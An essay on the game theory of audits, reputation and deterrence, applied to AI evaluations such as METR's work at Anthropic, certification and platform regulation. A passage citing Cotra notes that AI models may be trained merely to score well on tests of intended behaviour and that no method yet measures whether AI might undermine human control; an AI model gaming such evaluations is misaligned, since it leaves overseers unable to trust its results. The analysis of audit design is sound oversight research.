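# Reputation and deterrence through auditing: what game theory says about transparency in AI certification and platform governance

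## What is being audited, and what can be made public?

An audit is an outsider's examination of an organisation's conduct, records or products. Accountants audit company books, tax authorities audit returns, and health inspectors visit restaurant kitchens. Auditors rarely have time to check everything, so much of the benefit has to come from people who behave well because they might be checked. Economists study this effect with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Game theory also applies to publicity, because what an organisation expects from an audit depends on what it knows about the auditor's habits and on who will learn the result.

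Audits of artificial intelligence are recent, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. They distinguish two jobs that the word "audit" covers. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. An auditor may do either or both. The difference matters for deterrence because a company can pass verification by claiming very little.

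### Three cases

From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked inside Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They were there to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, which means they cannot hold shares in the company.

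METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. But METR can disagree in public, and has done so. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Whether such a finding has consequences for Anthropic depends on the customers, investors and lawmakers who read it.

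The second case is a company that sells software for screening job applicants and wants a certificate to show to employers. It chooses a certification body, pays the fee and submits the product. The body can only refuse the certificate or withdraw it later. The real penalty comes from employers who will not buy software without the label. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe certification as formal recognition, often after an audit, that a company meets some benchmark. They say that companies improve because the process is public, but this claim about incentives needs an argument. *AI Certification* names two common ways certification can fail: the company displays the label without adopting the practices it stands for, or it meets every requirement and the programme still misses its goal.

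The third case has two layers. A video platform checks what its users post, at its own expense, and punishes users by deleting posts or closing accounts. A regulator in turn checks the platform. The regulator is funded by taxes or industry fees and can impose legal penalties, as the European Commission can under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Because the platform is both auditor and audited, a rule that makes it strict with users does not necessarily make it honest with the regulator.

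In all of these cases, the *firm* is the audited party, whether an AI developer, a company that deploys AI or a platform. An *auditor* is anyone who examines a firm's conduct or product. An *inspector* is an auditor with public authority, whose findings can lead to a penalty. METR has no such authority, so it is an auditor but not an inspector. A *certifier* is an auditor that issues a label or certificate, usually for a fee from the firm. When a platform polices its users, each user has the firm's role in the models and the platform has the inspector's, though without public authority.

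### Five things to publish

Transparency in auditing involves several separate choices, each of which informs different people. A *transparency lever* is a choice about which part of auditing to make public: the schedule, the fact that an audit took place, its result, the test, or the auditor's own record. The auditor does not always make this choice. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers who give outsiders access to non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

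**The schedule** matters mostly to the firm. If the auditor announces a frequency ("we audit one firm in five each year"), the firm can work out its chances of being audited. If the auditor announces a date, the firm knows when to behave well. AI developers have long had something close to an announced date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Some of the most serious risks may arise months earlier, while the developer is already using the model internally, and such tests come too late for those. A published schedule also raises the problem of *commitment*, the auditor's ability to bind itself in advance to the policy it announces. A firm has little reason to fear a schedule that the auditor can quietly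 drop once audits become expensive.

**The fact that an audit took place** reveals more about the auditor than about the firm. Other firms learn that the auditor is active, and outsiders learn which firms it has audited but not what it found. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the exact dates of its assessment, February 16 to March 16, and names the four participants (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), so readers can infer which developers did not take part. Publishing every audit also exposes *audit silence*, a period in which no audit takes place. If auditors keep their audits secret, a firm that hears nothing about its competitors cannot tell whether they passed or were not audited.

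Customers, investors and the public usually want to know **the result**. A *clean audit* is one that found no violation. If nobody publishes that result, it is a *silent audit*, which only the firm and the auditor know about, so customers have no more reason to trust the firm than before. There are many options between full publication and silence. For example, Brundage and colleagues would give the complete report to the firm's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version.

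The redacted version can leave out a great deal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings relied on the missing material. That right is useful because readers who know that evidence is missing can discount the conclusions accordingly. Even an unredacted sentence can leave out information. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of one Anthropic risk report. The public version described the speed-up of research as "not yet" a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one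 leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was true of that indicator, but few readers would have guessed how close to 2 it was.

**The test** means the questions, measurements and pass marks. Publishing it lets outsiders judge what a pass means and shows an honest firm what to fix. It also makes *gaming* possible, which is improving the audited measure without improving the conduct it stands for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees this danger in AI already, because developers report scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, and it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without one, outsiders who cannot see the evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgment.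 Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible where feasible, and also want the criteria protected against gaming. An auditor may not be able to do both fully.

**The auditor's own record** covers its past verdicts and mistakes, who pays it, and the conditions under which it works. Readers use the record to decide how much to trust a verdict. Firms can also use it to find the auditor most likely to pass them, so Brundage and colleagues pair mandatory disclosure of financial ties with standard contract terms that keep companies from shopping around. Some AI evaluators now negotiate for this kind of openness. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement of six people at OpenAI, and calls OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot. OpenAI's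 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its outside assessors.

### Deterrence as a comparison of two sums

In the simplest account of how auditing changes a firm's behavior, the firm compares its gain from a violation with its expected loss. Let *g* be the firm's gain from an undetected violation, *p* the probability of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects a violation, and *f* the penalty. If the firm keeps its gain even when the auditor catches it, the expected loss is *p* × *d* × *f*, and the firm no longer expects to profit from a violation once that product reaches *g*.

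Suppose a developer can save $100,000 by skipping a safety check that it has promised to run. The penalty is $1 million, and an audit would discover the omission nine times in ten. If the chance of an audit is one in four, the expected loss from skipping is 0.25 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $225,000, so the developer does better to run the check. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is only $90,000, so skipping pays. The *deterrence threshold*, the lowest audit probability at which violating no longer pays, lies between these two probabilities.

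The developer acts on its beliefs about *p*, *d* and *f*, and publication affects deterrence by changing those beliefs. News of audits at other firms changes its estimate of *p*. A leaked or published test lowers *d* for a firm that is willing to game it. A published result can raise *f* by adding lost customers to any fine. When the auditor has no power to punish, as with METR, *f* is almost entirely the trust and business the developer loses. If such an auditor doesn't publish its findings, *f* falls to roughly zero, and even constant auditing deters nobody unless the firm's own managers act on the findings.

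### Reputation as a probability

In game theory, a player's reputation is the probability that others assign to the player being of a certain fixed type. A *committed type* acts the same way whatever the incentives, for example by always complying or always auditing. A *strategic type* does whatever best serves its interests. Outsiders cannot see the type, so they infer it from what the player does and revise the probability using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

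Suppose customers believe there is a 0.5 probability that a firm is committed to honesty. A firm of the other type always violates, and the audit catches 90% of violators and never accuses a firm that complied. Among 200 such firms, the 100 honest ones all pass, as do 10 of the 100 violators. Since 100 of the 110 firms that pass are honest, a customer who hears of a clean audit should raise the probability from 0.5 to 100/110, or about 0.91. A second clean audit would raise it to 100/101, or about 0.99, but only if the second auditor's misses are independent of the first's. If both auditors use the same test and the same ten violators know how to beat it, the probability stays at 0.91.

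The example also assumed that dishonest firms violate regardless of the audit, which is odd in a theory of deterrence. Write λ for the belief that the firm is committed to honesty and σ for the probability that a strategic firm violates. After a clean audit the belief becomes

λ′ = λ / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *d*σ)].

When σ is 1, the belief is 0.91, as above. If strategic firms violate only half the time, it is about 0.65. If fear of the audit makes them all comply, σ is 0 and the belief stays at 0.5, since every firm passes. Customers therefore learn least about a firm's character from a clean audit when auditing works best, though they can still rely on the firm's conduct as long as the audits continue.

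In *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), a firm and an inspector meet repeatedly, each unsure of the other's type. Everyone sees whether the inspector audits, but the firm's conduct stays hidden unless an audit reveals it. The inspector's reputation, μ, is the belief that it is the type that always audits. If μ starts at 0.2 and a strategic inspector audits half the time, one visible audit raises μ to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. One period without an audit sends μ to zero, because the committed type never skips, a standard that few real agencies could meet. The skipped audit leaves the firm's reputation, λ, unchanged, since nobody saw what the firm did. A detected violation takes λ to zero and, in the basic version, ends the relationship. Lukyanov has since replaced this model with a different one.

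Models of this kind also use discounting and equilibrium. *Discounting* means that a payoff next period counts for a fraction δ of the same payoff today. If δ is 0.9 per year, a loss of $100,000 next year counts as much as a loss of $90,000 now. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, given beliefs consistent with those strategies.

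Reputation deters some firms but not others, partly because firms discount the future at different rates. A start-up that expects to run out of money within months has little use for customers' trust next year. Publicity also has mixed effects. Publishing the test makes a pass easier to interpret but also easier to fake. Publishing every audit lets firms see both when the inspector is active and when the inspector has stopped. The question is therefore which disclosures deter misconduct, under what conditions, and when they backfire.

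## How much auditing does deterrence need when no one has a reputation?

The comparison of a firm's gain with its expected penalty goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to crime in 1968. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, restate the model's prediction that raising either the penalty or the chance of detection reduces crime. Becker took the chance of detection as given, but inspectors choose whether to audit. Audits take time and money, so inspectors have little reason to audit firms they expect to comply. The *inspection game* adds the inspector's choice to Becker's comparison.

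### One firm and one inspector

The firm decides whether to violate a rule. The inspector decides whether to audit, without knowing what the firm has done. They meet once, each knows what the other stands to gain and lose, and neither has a reputation to protect.

A firm that complies gets 0, and a firm that violates undetected gets *g*. An audit costs the inspector *c* and detects a violation with probability *d*. A detected firm gives up its gain and pays the penalty *f*, while the inspector gets a benefit *r*, such as professional credit. An undetected violation costs the inspector ℓ, perhaps because someone will later ask why nobody stopped it. (The earlier calculation let a detected firm keep its gain. Taking the gain away makes deterrence slightly easier: the developer tempted to skip a safety check now complies at an audit probability of 10.1% instead of 11.1%.)

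The table shows average payoffs when *g* = 1, *f* = 4, *d* = 0.9, *c* = 0.3, *r* = 1 and ℓ = 1.

| | Inspector audits | Inspector does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | Firm: *g* − *d*(*g* + *f*) = −3.5. Inspector: *dr* − (1 − *d*)ℓ − *c* = 0.5 | Firm: *g* = 1. Inspector: −ℓ = −1 |
| Firm complies | Firm: 0. Inspector: −*c* = −0.3 | Firm: 0. Inspector: 0 |

No pair of predictable choices is stable. If the inspector always audits, the firm complies, and the audits are a waste of money. If the inspector then stops auditing, the firm violates the rules, and auditing is worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

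For the firm, violating pays *g* − *pd*(*g* + *f*) on average and complying pays 0. These are equal at the deterrence threshold:

*p*\* = *g* / [*d*(*g* + *f*)] = 1 / (0.9 × 5) = 0.222.

Now write *a* for the probability that the firm violates. An audit costs the inspector *c*. With probability *ad* it finds a violation, which turns a loss of ℓ into a gain of *r*. Auditing is therefore better than not auditing by *ad*(*r* + ℓ) − *c*, which is zero when

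*a*\* = *c* / [*d*(*r* + ℓ)] = 0.3 / (0.9 × 2) = 0.167.

This doesn't require firms to choose at random. If the inspector faces 1,000 firms that look alike from outside, the same numbers mean that 167 violate and the inspector audits 222. The violators could be the firms with the most to gain from violating.

### The paradox of penalties

Neither the firm's gain nor its penalty appears in the formula for *a*\*. If lawmakers double the penalty from 4 to 8, *p*\* falls to 1 / (0.9 × 9) = 0.123, but the violation rate stays at 0.167. The inspector responds to the higher penalty by auditing less, which cancels the extra deterrence. Among the 1,000 firms, audits fall from 222 to 123, and the number of violators caught falls from 33 to about 19.

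The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) modeled crime as a game between criminals and police. He called the usual approach the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a contest with an opponent as a decision made alone. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) reached the same conclusion with two other models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two choices. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his critique of policy analysis had survived the many replies to it.

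According to the formula, violations fall when auditing becomes more attractive to the inspector. Halving the cost of an audit to 0.15 halves *a*\* to 0.083. So does raising the inspector's detection benefit from 1 to 3.

The paradox also assumes that the inspector can audit at the rate *p*\*, which matters wherever auditors are scarce. Suppose the inspector has enough staff to audit only 15% of firms. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 22.2%, so every firm violates even if the inspector audits at full capacity. With a penalty of 8, the threshold drops to 12.3%, which the inspector can reach, and the violation rate falls from 100% to 16.7%. Raising the penalty again, to 16, would not lower the violation rate any further.

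### Do people behave this way?

Field studies disagree on whether harsher punishment reduces crime. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, proposed the game as an explanation for the many studies that found no effect, and designed a laboratory experiment to test it. But Rauhut and Junker list others that did find an effect. In the field it is hard to tell whether a penalty failed because offenders ignored it or because inspectors inspected less.

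Rauhut and Junker could observe both potential thieves and their inspectors. Their 196 subjects, at the University of Leipzig, earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in groups of four. Two players could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to check on them. A thief gained 5 points, and the penalty if caught was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Caught thieves kept their gain in this version, so theft stopped paying at an inspection rate of 5/6, or 83%, under the low penalty and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one. The predicted theft rate was 50% under both penalties.

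The higher penalty reduced inspection, as the game predicts, but it also reduced theft. In the sessions that began with the low penalty, theft typically fell from 54–66% of decisions to 33–46% after the penalty rose. Inspection fell from roughly 48–56% to 31–40%, much less than the predicted drop from 83% to 20%, so the higher penalty still deterred some theft. Inspectors checked too rarely under the low penalty, when theft was profitable on average, and more often than necessary under the high penalty, when thieves lost money.

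Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people reason imperfectly about their opponents. Their computer simulations fit the data best when about half of each player's decision was random noise, and they acknowledge that the simulated results depend largely on the kind of noise they chose. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the exact prediction fails than of why it fails. It also does not show whether an agency that has watched violation rates for years would adjust more fully than students did in fifteen rounds.

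In a newer experiment, enforcers did the opposite of what was predicted. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose how much to spend on detection after seeing the penalty. Enforcers bought more detection at higher penalties when a participant had chosen the penalty, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. The researchers suggest that enforcers care more about catching offenders when the penalty expresses someone's intention, a motive that the inspection game leaves out. There is little evidence on the highest penalties, however, because only 27 of the 151 groups with a chosen penalty had one of the two highest levels.

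Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulate citizens and inspectors who sometimes copy a peer who has just done better, without any strategic reasoning. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles. Average crime over a cycle equals the equilibrium rate, so the penalty still doesn't affect it. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, chance eventually leads everyone in each group to behave the same way, and the penalty affects which behaviour they settle on. Crime usually died out when the penalty was very large and also when it barely exceeded the gain from crime. Everyone was most likely to become a criminal when the penalty was in between.

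This is a weaker answer to Tsebelis than the title suggests. The model divides every player's chance of switching strategy by the largest payoff difference in the game, so a huge fine for citizens also makes inspectors slower to switch. Ishikawa and Fontanari's high-penalty result depends on that slowness, and it is hard to see why a bigger fine would produce it in a real agency. The simulated citizens also never experiment, so once no criminals are left, nobody tries crime again, even if inspections have stopped. The effect of the penalty also disappears when citizens vastly outnumber inspectors.

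### What a binding audit rate buys

So far the inspector has decided on each audit when the time comes. Suppose instead that it publicly commits to an audit probability of 0.23, just above the threshold. The expected payoff from violating is then 1 − 0.23 × 0.9 × 5 = −0.035, so every firm complies. The next table compares the two situations for 1,000 firms. In the cases with commitment, the audit rate is slightly above the figure shown.

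| | Audit rate | Violations | Violators caught | Inspector's average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, penalty 4 | 22.2% | 167 | 33 | −0.167 |
| No commitment, penalty 8 | 12.3% | 167 | 19 | −0.167 |
| Commitment, penalty 4 | 22.2% | 0 | 0 | −0.067 |
| Commitment, penalty 8 | 12.3% | 0 | 0 | −0.037 |

The inspector carries out almost the same number of audits with or without commitment. But an uncommitted inspector audits only because some firms violate. If all of them complied, each audit would cost 0.3 and find nothing, so the inspector would stop, and the firms know this. A committed inspector keeps auditing even when the audits find nothing.

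An announcement therefore helps only if it is binding; otherwise the violation rate returns to one in six. Commitment also restores some of the value of penalties. Doubling the penalty now saves nearly half the audit budget while violations stay at zero.

Recent work on audit design mostly assumes that the auditor commits to a policy in advance. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that pays benefits based on what applicants report about themselves and commits to an audit probability for each possible report. In their simplest example, half of the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and an applicant caught falsely claiming the higher amount pays 4. If the agency audits claims of 2 with probability *p*, an applicant entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4*p* by lying and 1 by being honest, so the threshold is one quarter. At exactly one quarter these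 applicants are indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume that they do whatever is worst for the agency, which gives it a payoff of 0.25. Slightly above one quarter, everyone tells the truth and the payoff is almost 1.875. A cautious agency should therefore audit slightly more than the threshold, since falling just short lowers its payoff far more than slightly overshooting.

Das and colleagues also show that when penalties are higher, an agency can save money by cutting its audit rates in proportion, without changing anyone's incentives. They find that the agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the overall pattern of reports, provided that penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than the payments people might falsely claim. Even this flexible policy is a commitment, because the agency announces beforehand how it will respond to each pattern. Part of the proof relies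 on a threat to audit everybody if the reports look wrong, and an agency that could change its mind might not carry out that threat.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) applies the same logic to automated scoring. Its main example is a lender that scores applicants partly on claims that are easy to fake, such as self-reported assets. The lender sets a detection rate and a penalty, and applicants see both before they apply. They stop faking once the detection rate times what they lose if caught is at least what they save by faking. In the paper's worked case, an applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or fake the asset figure, which costs 0.2, and loses 2 if caught. The threshold detection rate is (0.6 − 0.2) / 2, or 20%, so the applicant fakes the figure when the rate is 5% and earns the credential when it is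 40%.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add the possibility that an audit wrongly flags an honest applicant. Auditing beyond the level that makes faking unprofitable then harms honest applicants without deterring anyone, so they recommend stopping at that level. A lender that doesn't bear this harm prefers the harshest penalty allowed and very little detection, because detection costs money, while a planner who counts the harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. Das and colleagues see only benefits in higher penalties because they assume audits never make mistakes, and they name imperfect verification as an open problem.

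A single announced audit rate may also fail to stop every violation. When applicants differ in how much they lose if caught, a rate high enough to deter those with the most to lose may not deter the rest. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best rate often leaves some faking, because deterring the last few applicants would take more auditing than it is worth. Remaining violations therefore don't prove that the audit policy has failed.

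### When nobody can see the audit rate

An inspector can commit to an audit rate without announcing it, and people then respond to what they believe the rate is. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that people never overestimate it, so an announced rate deters at least as much as a secret one for the same spending. If people do overestimate the rate, the inspector can spend less to deter them by keeping it secret. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also note that if the inspector neither announces a rate nor commits to one, the problem turns back into an inspection game with mixed strategies, in which violations occur.

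Friehe and colleagues measured such beliefs directly. Their potential takers knew the penalty but not the detection rate, and could earn money by guessing the rate correctly for each possible penalty. On average the guesses barely changed with the penalty, because about a third of these subjects expected more detection at higher penalties and about a third expected less. Higher penalties still reduced taking, as Becker's comparison implies when beliefs about detection stay fixed. But a regulator that publishes only its fines cannot rely on firms to infer how often it audits. If it wants them to know, it has to publish the rate too and give them a reason to believe it.

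In a game played once, a firm's reason to believe that the inspector will audit as promised has to come from outside the game, for example from a law that fixes the audit rate. The firm cannot check whether the inspector kept its word in the past or learn from a competitor's audit, and no customers or investors react to the result. If an inspector expects to meet many firms, and each can see how it treated earlier ones, it might keep auditing without a law, because skipping audits now would lead later firms to expect fewer.

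## What do firms learn from other firms' audits, and from audits that never come?

Firms seldom know how often an inspector audits, but they hear about competitors it has punished. When police crack down on an offence, offending often stays low for a while after the crackdown ends, which the criminologist Lawrence Sherman called *residual deterrence*. Dilmé and Garrett's *Residual Deterrence* (2017) cites studies that found similar reactions among companies. Bread manufacturers lowered their mark-ups after price-fixing prosecutions, and paper mills broke pollution limits less often after the government fined other mills nearby. The inspection game cannot explain this, even if one inspector plays it with a long series of firms, because a past conviction does not change what either side stands to gain.

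### Why a conviction deters for a while

Dilmé and Garrett attribute this to inspections costing more to start than to continue. An inspector new to an industry has to hire specialists, learn how the industry works and read the case law. When the US Federal Trade Commission began pursuing large companies over privacy in the late 2000s, it had to pay for a new forensics laboratory.

In the model, an inspector meets a series of firms, one per period. Each firm knows its own gain from a violation and has no stake in later periods. The inspector pays for every inspection, pays an extra start-up cost whenever it resumes inspecting after a break, and earns a reward for every conviction. An inspection always catches a violator. Firms see convictions, but not inspections that find nothing.

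A conviction proves that the inspector was active in the last period. An active inspector can keep inspecting without paying the start-up cost again, so the next firms consider an inspection fairly likely, and only those with the most to gain violate. If no further conviction follows, firms gradually come to think inspection less likely, because an active inspector would probably have caught somebody by then. Violations rise back to a baseline and stay there until the next conviction. The inspector has a reason to keep inspecting while violations are low, because if it stopped, it would have to pay the start-up cost again once they returned.

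On this account, firms that take care after a competitor's conviction are right to do so, but they might instead be giving too much weight to recent news. Dilmé and Garrett point to a police crackdown in the Georgetown area, where arrests and fines rose for six months while crime fell modestly. If only perceptions had changed, arrests should have fallen along with crime. But overreaction to recent news seems to fit another of their cases better. English soldiers in the First World War deserted slightly less after the army executed deserters, although there is no evidence that the risk of execution had risen.

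### How a higher penalty can raise violations

An earlier version of the paper, by Dilmé and Garrett (2015), assumes all firms have the same gain, which makes the formulas simple enough to work by hand. Suppose an inspection costs 1, starting up costs another 3, a conviction is worth 10 to the inspector, and δ is 0.9. As before, a firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if caught. After a conviction, no firm violates for two periods. The firm in the third period violates with probability 9%, and later firms with probability 18% until the next conviction. The long-run average probability of a violation is 16.4%.

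Without the start-up cost, the average would be only 10%. This cost is why a conviction deters other firms, but it also makes the inspector reluctant to start investigating, so violations have to be more common before an investigation is worthwhile. Residual deterrence therefore doesn't show that an inspector is effective. Dilmé and Garrett note that an agency whose convictions deter for longer may just be slower to start new investigations.

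Doubling the penalty to 8 lowers the deterrence threshold from one in five to one in nine, and the inspector inspects less, as in Tsebelis's game. The violation rate stayed the same in that game, but it rises here because fewer inspections lead to fewer convictions. In the example, convictions come every 53 periods on average instead of every 31, so there are fewer quiet spells, and the average violation rate rises from 16.4% to 17.0%.

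An unexpected doubling of the penalty has the opposite effect at first. Firms stop violating for two periods, as they do after a conviction. A study of the months after a penalty increase could therefore find deterrence, while a study of the following decades would find slightly more violations.

This effect is so small that it would reverse if inspectors responded to higher penalties as weakly as they did in Rauhut and Junker's experiment, where they cut inspections by much less than the theory predicted. Dilmé and Garrett warn that the result depends on what the inspector does with the time it saves. They would expect higher penalties to reduce violations in the long run if the inspector always inspected some industry and only switched between industries.

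The model also assumes an inspector that wants convictions. In their 2017 version, Dilmé and Garrett consider one that cares only about preventing violations. Such an inspector may still inspect, because a conviction can deter violations for several periods. But in a second equilibrium, firms ignore convictions, the inspector gains nothing by obtaining one, and every firm violates. With this kind of inspector, a conviction deters other firms only if they expect more inspections to follow.

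### When firms test the inspector

*Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-period model in which firms test a regulator through their own misconduct while the regulator tries to build a reputation for strictness. Dilmé and Garrett's firms, by contrast, never violate just to find out what the inspector will do. Chen and colleagues compare an opaque setting with a transparent one, in which each firm can see the other's misconduct and the regulator's response.

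Transparency lets firms learn about the regulator from each other's experience, and it means one firm's misconduct can change how the regulator enforces the rules against the other. Both effects deter misconduct unless the regulator is especially concerned about its reputation, in which case the effect on enforcement encourages misconduct and outweighs the deterrent effect of learning. A strong reputation always benefits the regulator when firms can't see each other's experience, but often hurts it when they can.

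We therefore shouldn't assume that a strict regulator should publicise everything it does. How far this applies depends on whose opinion the regulator cares about. *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission changed its visible enforcement output almost immediately after blows to its reputation. It attributes part of the response to growing scrutiny from the overseers of the offices involved, rather than to a wish to signal to the public. A regulator that mainly wants to satisfy its overseers may not behave like the one in the model.

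### Evidence from fines and press releases

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by US pulp and paper mills. They estimated that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of this drop came from the regulator's reputation, with other mills in the state responding nearly as strongly as the fined mill. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. However, regulators choose when to fine, so it is hard to rule out other changes in the state at the same time.

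Johnson (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *Regulation by Shaming*. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had similar violations and penalties, but OSHA publicised only those above it. After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

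Since the penalties were nearly equal, the publicity must account for most of the difference. It could have raised employers' estimate of *p*, the chance of an inspection, or added public embarrassment to *f*, the penalty. Johnson's evidence points more towards the penalty, because employers seem to have feared costly reactions from their own workers. If so, the study supports naming violators but provides little evidence on whether Dilmé and Garrett's explanation is right.

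Deterrence seems to depend on closeness to the punished firm as well as on information about the punishment. *Punish One, Teach a Hundred* examines how Chinese state-owned companies reacted after the authorities punished one of them for fraudulent loan guarantees. Those in the same location cut their own guarantees more than state-owned companies elsewhere or private companies nearby did, although all of them had access to the news. The reaction was stronger where chief executives had more reason to worry about their careers. A national database of penalties may therefore deter less than local news of the same cases.

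Firms can also learn how to avoid detection. Chile bans the sale of hake, a common fish, every September, and *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) follows market vendors during the ban. Among vendors selling hake, the share who sold it as "frozen", a way around the ban, rose from 1.5% at the start of the month to 16% the next week, 53% the week after, and 71% by the end of the month. Inspections reduced sales of fresh, visible hake more than an information campaign did, but when the researchers also counted hidden and frozen fish, the campaign had reduced sales more. Johnson's measure, violations that inspectors find, could miss this kind of adaptation too.

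### Naming companies in an AI audit

The best-known comparison in AI begins with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It named three companies, whose software all did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added two companies.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
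|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos sold similar products and could read the same news, yet their error rates were still in the same range as the named companies' original rates. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have improved somewhat. The named companies also knew what the test was, so some of their improvement could have come from gaming it.

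Still, the paper mills responded differently. When one mill was fined, the others responded almost as strongly as it did. A likely reason is that the inspector could fine them next. Buolamwini and Gebru could not fine anyone, and a company they had not named had lost nothing so far.

Amazon disputed the second audit's findings. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw features that infer gender, age and emotion from faces. The audits helped put these products under scrutiny, but the timing suggests the protests mattered at least as much in 2020.

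### When no audit comes

Firms can also learn something when no audit comes. In Lukyanov's 2025 model, one skipped audit destroys an inspector's reputation. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) replaces that model with one in which audits can fail to happen for other reasons. A *constrained* inspector lacks the capacity to audit often. A *functioning* inspector chooses how hard to try, and trying harder makes an audit more likely but not certain. The firm sees whether an audit takes place, but not the effort behind it. A detected violation ends the relationship, as when a regulator removes a firm from the market.

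In Lukyanov's main example, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time. A functioning one audits 20% of the time with low effort and 80% with maximum effort. The payoffs are the same as in the inspection game above, so the deterrence threshold is again 0.222.

Suppose the firm thinks both kinds of inspector equally likely and expects a functioning one to try its hardest. It then expects an audit with probability 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.41, well above the threshold. Now a period passes without an audit. A constrained inspector misses 98% of the time and a functioning one 20%, so the probability that the inspector is constrained rises to

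0.98 / (0.98 + 0.20) = 0.83.

The expected audit rate for the next period is 0.83 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.8 = 0.15, or 15%. That is below the threshold, so a firm that looks only one period ahead violates. A second missed audit brings the expected rate down to 5%.

The inspector's actual capacity has not changed. If it is functioning, its true audit rate is still 80%, and it now has a strong reason to audit because all strategic firms are violating. A firm that violates against such an inspector loses 2.6 on average. But the firm thinks it is probably facing a constrained inspector, against which a violation earns 0.91, so overall it expects to gain about 0.3. Lukyanov calls this a *capacity trap*. More effort can get the inspector out only if it produces an audit that the firm can see.

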